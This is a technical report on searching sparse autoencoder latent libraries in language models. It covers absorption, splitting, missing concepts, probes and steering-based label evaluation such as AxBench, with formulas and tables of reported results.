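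| Units | Best of five PRISM labels | Average PRISM label | Earlier method's single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A method scored on the best of five labels has an advantage over one scored on a single label. For GPT-2 XL, the best of five labels taken at random from other neurons scored 0.65, which matches the earlier method. PRISM scored 0.85, well above that, so clustering finds real meanings in neurons. For SAE latents, clustering brought no clear gain.

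Clustering could still help with a latent that is obviously mixed. A library could store each cluster's label as a separate entry, so that searches for "baked goods" and "website tracking" would each match the "cookies" latent at full similarity. This would make the latent easier to find, but it would still give false alarms. Clustering can also make a latent look mixed when it isn't. PRISM treats dissimilar labels as a sign of polysemanticity, but a latent for tokens ending in "u" would get five dissimilar labels if the explainer described the topics of the texts.

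A threshold helps if the meanings activate the latent at different strengths. Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability that an activation $x$ belongs to concept $i$ as

$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_{m} f_m(x)},$$

if all the concepts are equally common. An activation that is four times as likely under "sports" as under "business", and doesn't occur for the other topics, is 80% likely to indicate sports.

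They tested this by removing a concept from the model, reducing each activation in proportion to that probability. For news topics in one of the larger SAEs, this was as selective as switching the latents off completely, lowering accuracy by 0.60 more on the target topic than on the others. But it did far less damage to the model's general predictions, raising perplexity by 0.23 instead of 4.76. The strength of an activation therefore helps identify which concept is present. Nobody seems to have tested such thresholds for improving search results, and they can't help if both meanings activate the latent equally strongly, as the two kinds of cookies might.

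It may be better to use another SAE for the same layer. A wider one is a sensible first choice, since wider SAEs showed less mixing in both the hedging experiment and the comparison with neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same for models that handle images. However, latents in wider SAEs miss more of the texts they should fire on. If several SAEs of the same width are available, their L0 is also worth comparing. For Gemma 2 2B, an L0 near 200 is probably safer than one near 20.

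Standard quality scores are a poor guide to this choice. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested SAEs on words with several meanings in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). Designs that balanced reconstruction and sparsity better didn't necessarily separate the meanings better. Mencattini and colleagues argue that polysemanticity should fall as an SAE is allowed more active latents or more error, but SAEBench's label score implied the opposite in 89% of the relevant pairs of Gemma SAEs of one design. Their theorem is about the best possible SAEs and the test used trained ones, so the result is a reason to be cautious about the label score but doesn't prove that it fails.

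New training methods may eventually produce cleaner libraries. Levinson trains a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the first one's directions from a few shared parts, and penalises any direction that is easy to rebuild. This separated the two meanings of "too" and split a latent for "let" into suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of subject ("Let me now turn to") and permission. But the average improvement was small. The mean fuzzing score in GPT-2 Large rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE.

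## What to conclude when no matching latent is found

A label search always returns something, so a search has failed only when none of the top results matches its label when tested on custom text. This can happen even if the model represents the concept well. The table lists nine possible causes, ordered roughly from quickest to slowest to test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
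| Wrong wording | Run a few texts about the concept and read the labels of the most active latents | A fitting label in other words |
| Wrong layer | Do the same at other layers | A fitting label at another layer |
| Missing or false label | Score every latent in the SAE on labelled texts, ignoring the labels | One latent with a high F1 and a blank or unrelated label |
| Latent too rare to label | Check that latent's density | Almost no activations in the library's sample |
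| Splitting | Combine the best latents one at a time | Two or three together do much better than the best one |
| Absorption | See what fires on the texts they still miss | Latents for individual words or cases |
| Concept the SAE never learned | Train a probe on the raw activations | The probe does well, and no small set of latents comes close |
| Concept not stored as one direction | Plot the activations for a range of related values | The points form a curve |
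| Concept the model lacks | Ask the model questions that need the concept | It fails, and so do probes at every layer |

If rewording the query and changing the layer still turn up no match, this supports only the claim that the library has no label for the concept. Showing that the SAE has no latent for it requires labelled texts, and any claim about the model itself requires a probe.

### Wording, layer and label

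Suppose someone searches for the London borough of Hackney and finds no matching latent. If a sentence about Hackney activates a latent labelled "districts of East London", the query was too narrow. If no relevant latent activates, the next step is to try another layer.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a reason to expect different layers to have different latents. The team looked for the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer that contributed most to an answer. For some prompts, these mainly reflected the input or the coming output, with no interesting steps in between. The team suspects that the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer, and it did find intermediate steps for various tasks using preliminary SAEs at other layers.

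A search can also miss a latent by checking the wrong token. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B identifies the first letter of a word. After layer 17, changing the activations at the word itself had little effect on the answer, because the model had already copied the letter to the end of the prompt. Someone searching for a first-letter latent at layer 20 should therefore check the last token as well as the word.

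If a latent scores well on labelled texts but has an unrelated label, the label is probably wrong. Some latents are hard to describe from the texts that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* mentions a latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern except that such a word is likely to come next, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. An explainer that reads only the activating texts could easily miss the connection, and then a search for "reputation" would miss the latent.

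### Latents too rare to label

Paulo and colleagues counted how often each of the about 131,000 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B fired over 10 million tokens. The counts depended heavily on the text and on passage length.

| Text | Tokens per passage | Never fired | Fired 200 times or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama v2 (web text) | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| RedPajama v2 | 1,024 | 5% | – |
| The Pile (closer to the SAE's training data) | 256 | 1% | 15% |

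The labelling run used the settings in the top row, so the explainer had no examples for about 20,000 latents. Since only 1% of all latents never fired on the Pile, at least 14 in 15 of those 20,000 would have fired on other text. In a smaller SAE of about 16,000 latents for the same model, only around 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the web text. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE learned more latents specific to its training data.

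A latent has to fire in about one place per 250,000 tokens to supply the usual 40 contexts from 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens would supply about ten, which is nearly as good. The latents that a label search misses are those with very few examples or none.

Searchers can avoid this problem by using their own texts, since a sentence about Hackney will activate a Hackney latent however rare Hackney is in the library's sample. If the same latent fires on ten different sentences about Hackney and on nothing else, and its dashboard is almost empty, the searcher has found a good latent that nobody could label.

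### Splitting

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an SAE with about a million latents had one latent for San Francisco. An SAE with 4 million had two, and an SAE with 34 million had eleven, each for something more specific. A search of the largest SAE could therefore return eleven relevant labels, none of which covers the whole city.

Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with small probes, much as ESSI chooses its latents. They train a probe on the best few latents and measure how much F1 rises when they add one more. They count a rise of more than 0.03 as a split, a threshold they chose after looking at examples. For words beginning with "L", a second latent clearly raised F1 because one latent fired on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". For "N", extra latents hardly raised F1.

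Splitting does little harm once a searcher knows about it, because the parts have recognisable labels and can be used together.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to spot. Latent 6510 at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to fire on words that start with "S" and has an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to the various forms of "short", fires instead.

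Chanin and colleagues showed that latent 1085 also carries the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the two latents contribute about the same amount. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other latent did. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect after they removed the "S" component from its direction.

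An SAE folds a general feature into a more specific latent because this makes the latent activations sparser. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$, each of length 1, and the model's activation vector at "short" is $a + b$. Two separate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent along $a + b$ needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the vector just as well. The general "starts with S" latent can then be zero on "short".

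Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four concepts. The SAE recovered the concepts perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE learned this kind of gap, even though it had enough latents for all four.

To measure how common this is, they compared latents with a probe trained on the raw activations. They counted a case as absorption if the probe recognised the first letter, all the main latents for that letter were silent, and one other latent, whose direction partly matched the probe's, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is

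$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

"A is for Absorption" reports feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one, in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. No Gemma Scope SAE matched a linear probe at identifying a token's first letter. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents take over together or the main latent still fires weakly.

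A searcher's main risk is rejecting a good latent. Anyone who tested latent 6510 only on "short" would conclude that it had nothing to do with the letter S. Common, distinctive examples are especially risky because they are most likely to have their own latents. A test set should therefore include plenty of ordinary cases. If each text the latent misses activates a different narrow latent, and adding these latents one by one barely raises F1, absorption is more likely than splitting.

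### Why general and specific latents compete

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general explanation. It analyzes which sets of latents could be optimal for an SAE trained with the usual penalty on total activation. One result is that an optimal set can't contain a latent that is active only when another particular latent is active. Since all labradors are dogs, the SAE can't have both a latent for all dogs and a latent for all labradors. It can instead have a latent for each breed (splitting), or one for labradors and one for all other dogs (absorption).

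Dorrell checked this on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents broke the rule on text like the SAE's training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that responded to islands and beaches in ordinary web text responded to indentation in code. A searcher who works with code or another language should therefore be wary of an SAE trained on English web pages, since even labels that are correct for those pages may not apply.

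The theory covers idealised SAEs, and its conditions are necessary for an optimum but don't guarantee one. It also seems to conflict with another theory. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) predicts that large enough SAEs will have latents for both the general concept and the specific ones. Its experiments used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent activated on at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the main latent for "a" still activated on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other three groups, which now had their own latents. In much larger SAEs, F1 for the general concept rose again.

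A difference in how the SAEs enforce sparsity helps reconcile the two results. Dorrell's SAEs are penalized for every unit of activation, so merging two latents always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues' SAEs have a fixed limit on active latents per text, so merging helps only if the limit is too low. Their larger SAEs also had a higher limit, up to 128 active latents compared with 32 in the smallest. When they raised the limit for the smaller SAEs to match, the dip for "a" disappeared. Chanin and colleagues also found less absorption in SAEs with more active latents, so sparsity probably matters more than size.

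### Concepts that the SAE never learned

The completeness study in *Scaling Monosemanticity* provides the best evidence on missing concepts. For each concept, the team ran a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude labeled each latent, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept or part of it. In the largest SAE, the team found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them.

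The 60% figure could be too low if a borough's latent ranked sixth or had a poor label, or too high if labels that cover only part of a concept were counted as matches. But these errors are probably too small to explain the gap between what the model has learned and what the SAE contains.

The team then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below

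$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}},$$

where live latents are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | about 1 in a million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

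The largest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but represents concepts only about 11 times rarer, because most of its latents are dead. Some of the latents counted as dead may just fire rarely. A latent that fires at random, on average once per 12 million tokens, has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

If the same rule held for public libraries, an SAE with 16,384 latents would have an even chance of including a concept named once every 16,000 tokens, or roughly every 12,000 words. An SAE with 131,072 latents would have the same chance of including a concept named once in a 100,000-word novel. This extrapolates a long way from three SAEs for one model, and it applies only to concepts with a single unambiguous name, not to a tone or a behaviour, which has no word to count. Still, the rule suggests that a small Gemma SAE is unlikely to have a Hackney latent.

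In a study of image models, Klotz and colleagues matched latents to attributes that people had annotated, but their overall score doesn't measure how many concepts the SAE covers. The score is an average F1 over all the attributes, so 0.5 could mean that half the attributes have perfect latents or that all of them have mediocre ones.

An SAE can represent a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. To check, a searcher can train a probe on the raw activations and apply it to the SAE's reconstruction of them. If the probe still works, the concept is there but spread over several latents. If it works only on the reconstruction error, the SAE left the concept out. The error can hold a good deal of information, since the three Claude SAEs may explain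 as little as 65% of the variance in the activations.

Dorrell's theory shows why a faint concept can stay in the error permanently. Suppose that an SAE's error on some text has length $r$. A new latent pointing in exactly that direction, with activation $z$, would change the loss on that text from $r^2$ to

$$(r - z)^2 + 2\lambda z,$$

where $2\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of activation. This is lowest at $z = r - \lambda$, so if $r$ is no larger than $\lambda$, any positive activation makes the loss worse. Once this is true of every text, no number of extra latents will help. A lower penalty might, at some cost in sparsity.

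### Two SAEs trained on the same data

Which latents an SAE learns also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

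For SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared between SAEs. In a comparison of nine such SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. SAEs of the older ReLU type had more latents in common, and earlier studies of small ones for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Overlap fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training.

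Some of the unshared latents had good labels. In one SAE, a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. A search for court citations could therefore succeed or fail depending on which SAE the library included. On average, though, latents found in more of the SAEs had better label scores.

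Two SAEs can have different latents and still cover the same concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the best single latent for a given concept was about as accurate in the small runs as in the large one, and sometimes more accurate. That test uses a fixed list of fairly common concepts, for which most SAEs probably have a suitable latent. Peng and colleagues likewise found that common latents were the most likely to reappear in other SAEs. Whether an SAE has a suitable latent therefore probably depends most on luck when the concept is rare.

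When a search finds no matching latent, the obvious test is to search a second SAE trained on the same layer from a different random seed. Gemma Scope's SAEs for neighbouring layers are a poor substitute, because every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team. Results from neighbouring layers may therefore agree more than results from independently trained SAEs would.

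### Concepts that lie along a curve

A latent has one direction, but some concepts can't be represented along a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took sentences that differed only in one value, such as a day, colour or temperature, and plotted their activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The points formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. Moving the activations gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output just as gradually, so the model seems to use these shapes in its computation.

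They then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer and counted how many latents it took to rebuild each shape. A circle should in principle need only the few latents that span its plane, but accuracy kept rising well beyond that number because most latents covered only a short stretch of a curve and many overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

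The model's general representation of time is the whole curve, and no single latent has to match it. Someone who searches for "years" in such an SAE may therefore find labels about dates ending in 7 or about the 1980s and wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of time. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained from different random starts disagree partly because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve among latents.

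Comparing directions doesn't reliably identify the latents that belong together, so a list of a latent's nearest neighbours won't recover the curve. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to group latents, using the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between directions did not separate the three groups. Measures based on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked best. One of these measures recovered several known shapes without labelled data and found a new one, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The test used only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the grouping itself as unreliable because some latents respond to more than one concept.

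Anyone with the raw activations can easily make the plot. They need a few dozen sentences that differ in one value, and a principal component analysis to find the two or three directions in which the activations vary most. The method only works for concepts with an obvious range of values, though. It's hard to know what to vary for something like sarcasm.

### When the probe fails too

A probe on raw activations is useful because it doesn't depend on the SAE. If it does well at layer 12 and badly at layer 3, layer 12 is the place to search. If it does much better than the best latents, the problem is probably the SAE. Like a contrastive score, a successful probe can still mislead by picking up some other difference between the two sets of texts.

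A failed probe is much weaker evidence. There may be too few training texts, or the probe may read the wrong layer or token. The model may also store the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Researchers first read the state of the board from its activations with nonlinear probes, and Neel Nanda later showed that a linear representation existed after all. Whether a probe succeeds can depend on its form, and probably also on exactly what it is trained to predict.

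A positive control makes a failure more informative. If a probe for Hackney fails, the searcher can train the same kind of probe, on the same number of texts, for a borough that the SAE does have a latent for. If the second probe also fails, the problem is the method. If it succeeds, the Hackney failure is stronger evidence that the SAE has no latent for Hackney.

A searcher can also check the model's behaviour. Claude listed every London borough, so it had to represent them somehow, whatever the SAE contained. If a model can't answer any question about a concept, and linear and nonlinear probes fail at every layer while the controls succeed, it probably lacks the concept. Even then, the model may have the concept but show it only in situations that the texts didn't cover. Without all of this evidence, a searcher should report at most that a particular SAE, at a particular layer, has no latent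 that recognises the concept above a stated F1.

### Which remedies have measured gains

Using a larger SAE has the clearest measured benefit. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, larger SAEs covered rarer concepts in all four categories, and the two larger ones had a group of latents about earthquakes that the smallest lacked. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents had the best average F1 for prefixes, places and species, at every level from general to specific. About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents also had a match in every larger one, so the larger SAEs mostly kept those directions and added new ones.

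Larger SAEs also have drawbacks. Their latents fire less reliably on relevant texts, agree less between training runs and, in Gemma Scope, show more absorption. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes for image models. In Dorrell's theory, splitting never settles on a natural set of concepts. With enough latents, an SAE can end up with a separate one for every direction in which there is training data. A larger SAE is therefore a good option when the search is for a rare name, but it is doubtful that one would help with a broad concept that has already split.

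In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, more training data made latents more reproducible but didn't consistently reduce absorption or improve label scores. Training on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible gave better label scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but made reconstruction less accurate. The researchers didn't measure whether this method covered more concepts.

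For a specialised subject, it may be enough to add latents to an existing SAE. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) takes this approach. It describes earlier work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that some of the extra latents in a larger SAE capture information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others only refine what it had. Moving the latents with new information into the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction without making it much larger. Better reconstruction is a good sign, but it doesn't measure how many concepts were found.

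Nested (Matryoshka) SAEs are meant to reduce absorption. The only evidence here that they do is a single latent that fired on all of Lin's z-words, which is too little to show how often the design helps.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to make training itself more consistent. They prove that two SAEs with identical directions can still activate different latents on the same text, and they change a standard design to make both the directions and the activations more stable. Their two versions were more consistent between runs than the standard design and had lower reconstruction error. With SAEs like these, a failed search would depend less on the random seed, but a concept missing from one run would also be more likely to be missing from the next.

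## Testing whether a latent affects the model as its label says

A label written from activating texts describes when a latent fires, which can differ from how it affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give two examples from SAEs for Gemma 2. Latent 9508 at layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Raising it moderately after "She saw a" gave an ordinary sentence about a teacher. Raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Latent 8827 at layer 22 made the model write coherently about a girl with messy hair, but its top activating tokens included none of the hair words it promotes.

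Arad and colleagues call the first an input feature and the second an output feature. To tell them apart, they take the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list, and the output score measures how much the probability of a token on the list rises when they steer the latent. They scored 100 random latents from each layer. In the first half of the model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the reverse was true. Latents in the middle scored low on both, possibly because later layers still have to turn these latents' effects into words.

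### Clamping a latent or adding its direction

There are two common ways to steer with latent $i$. One adds a multiple of its direction $d_i$ to the activation vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i .$$

The other, clamping, sets the latent's activation to a chosen value $c$. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, the SAE encodes $x$ into activations $z$, the program replaces $z_i$ with $c$ to get $z'$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector. The program then adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

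$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + \big(x - \hat{x}(z)\big) = x + (c - z_i)\, d_i .$$

Without the added error term, a change in the model's output might come from the SAE's reconstruction errors.

In the invented three-neuron layer from the start of this report, $x$ was (3, 4, 2) and the "bridges" latent, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), had an activation of 5. Clamping the activation to 10 gives (6, 8, 2), while adding 10 times the latent's direction gives (9, 12, 2). The two edits are the same on tokens where the latent is inactive. Clamping to zero, or ablation, gives (0, 0, 2) and leaves the vector unchanged on tokens where the latent is inactive. Subtracting the direction everywhere would shift the vectors on those tokens in a way the latent never could, since its activation can't be negative.

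Different latents need different steering strengths. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that how densely other directions crowd around a latent's direction partly predicts how much steering it needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. A test at one fixed strength will therefore make some latents seem to have no effect and turn the output of others into gibberish.

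### Intervention scoring

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes a score for labels that describe effects. The model continues a prompt $x$ twice, once normally to give text $g$ and once with the latent steered to give text $i$. A scorer model then reads each text and records how probable it finds the label $z$. The score is the average gain,

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(z \mid g)\,\big].$$

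If the label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 50 after the steered text, that prompt contributes ln 20, or about 3.0.

A strong enough push makes almost any latent easy to describe, because a model that writes "hair hair hair" leaves little room for doubt. Comparing latents is fair only if the pushes are equally strong. The same activation value can be a nudge for one latent and a disaster for another, so Paulo and colleagues define strength by how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values:

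$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The tests used latents at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Labels for a trained SAE had higher intervention scores than labels for a randomly initialised one, and higher scores than labels shuffled between latents. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. This suggests that some latents with poor input labels, like the "reputation" latent, are easier to describe by what they make the model write. It doesn't mean that accurate input labels predict effects badly, because the comparison used two labels per latent, one written from activating texts and one from effects.

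### Labels written from effects on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war, so the latent seems to promote "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A search for "war" would miss this latent if its label were based only on the inputs that activate it.

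VocabProj and TokenChange are two ways of writing labels from a latent's effects. VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens the latent most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses, calculated much as they are for a dashboard. TokenChange runs 32 short prompts with the latent clamped to a high value and lists the tokens whose scores changed most. TokenChange takes more compute, but it measures an actual effect, including the contribution of later layers.

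One test of a label gives a judge model three sets of 12 texts. One set comes from steering the latent in question and the other two from steering random latents, with the size of the effect on next-token probabilities matched across all three. The judge has to pick the set that fits the label, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with Neuronpedia's labels, 54.9% with TokenChange's and 56.5% with VocabProj's.

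These scores are low. If the judge recognised the right set for some latents and guessed for the rest, it recognised the set for about 24% of latents with Neuronpedia's labels and 35% with VocabProj's. Labels from activating texts were better at predicting what activates a latent, as expected. For Gemma 2, combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests. VocabProj also needs no activating texts, so it can label latents that never fired in a library's sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels to find inputs that activated some supposedly dead latents.

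### Effects that don't appear as words

A latent can affect the model without promoting any recognisable set of tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, infer a latent's role from the weights alone. They compare its encoder weights with the model's input embeddings, and its direction with the output vocabulary. They also check how the next layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, would respond to the latent's output.

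By their criteria, about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model write towards a coherent group of output tokens. The exact percentages mean little, because they set each cutoff at the median of one chosen layer. The trend across layers is more informative, and it persisted when they moved the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers had coherent output tokens, compared with over half in the last layer. Latents with coherent input tokens were common in the early layers and rare after the first third of the model.

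Liu and Deng then switched latents off on the texts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a latent with coherent output tokens changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar latent without such tokens did. Other latents mainly affected attention. Removing one that controls a token's attention query changed the relevant attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a matched latent did. A steering test that only checks the output for words from the label could easily miss such an effect.

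### AxBench and the case against labelled latents

The best-known evidence that labels predict effects badly comes from AxBench. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and steered the model with each label's latent. For each label, they drew ten ordinary instructions, used five to choose the best steering strength, and scored the model's answers to the other five.

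A language model judges the answers with the same three 0-to-2 ratings and harmonic mean that Louapre used for the Eiffel Tower latent. Jørgensen and Hansen's examples show how strict this scoring is. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. Asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China recommended the Forbidden City. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

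The China answer is a bad chatbot response, but it is good evidence that the label "China" describes the latent's effect. The concept rating is therefore more relevant than the overall score for testing labels. AxBench's main averages, 0.165 for SAEs and 0.894 for prompting the model to include the concept, are overall scores.

Choosing latents by how well they separate texts with and without the concept didn't help. This method scored 0.186 and 0.143 at the two Gemma 2 9B layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the labelled latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar gap between the coefficients it used to select latents and the measured steering effects. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects and had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases across its four settings.

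### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. Their output score starts from the neutral prompt "In my experience,". After steering, they find the best-placed of the latent's 20 promoted tokens and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}},$$

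where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket stays above 0.99 even for a token ranked 1,000th. In practice, a score of 0.1 means that steering made one promoted token about 10 percentage points more likely.

This score doesn't use the label, so a latent with a false label can pass if it strongly promotes some word. A latent for a formal tone might fail because its effect is spread over hundreds of words.

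The table gives overall AxBench scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Labelled latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which holds against AxBench's published scores. But their own rerun scored higher than those published scores before any filtering, and compared with the rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also discards some concepts, so the filtered scores cover fewer than the 500 concepts used to score prompting. In a separate random sample of latents, a much looser cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60%. The higher average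 doesn't help someone whose only matching latent fails the filter.

### Relabelling latents from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well. In May 2026 they reported results for Gemma 2 9B with Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", as labels. They treated each latent as a detector that predicts a tag when the latent is active on more than a share $\tau$ of a post's tokens. They then scored every pair of latent and tag with a calibrated F1:

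$$F_1^{c} = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. To make scores for rare and common tags comparable, the weight $w$ adjusts the false positives as if every tag had the same frequency $\pi_0$, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 1 in 1,000.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so that $w$ is about 10. Latent A detects 60 of them with 5 false positives, and latent B detects 90 with 30 false positives. B scores higher on ordinary F1, by 0.82 to 0.73, but A scores higher on calibrated F1, by 0.57 to 0.37, because calibrated F1 gives far more weight to false positives.

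Jørgensen and Hansen found that the low setting worked much better, even though people often leave out tags for side topics and some of B's false positives could be posts that do mention baseball. They suggest that the low setting favours high thresholds and so the main topic of a post. Even the lowest threshold they tried requires a latent to be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens, which probably excludes many latents that fire on a single word.

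They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped latents with an output score below 0.001, and took the 50 best pairs from each forum. They then clamped each latent at strengths from 100 to 575 and chose its strength by cross-validation. On several forums, the average score was close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but still below prompting.

On the concept ratings, steering came close to prompting for the relabelled latents but fell clearly short for 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. AxBench's poor result for SAEs was therefore partly due to the labels it used, and a latent that fails a steering test under its Neuronpedia label may steer well under a better one.

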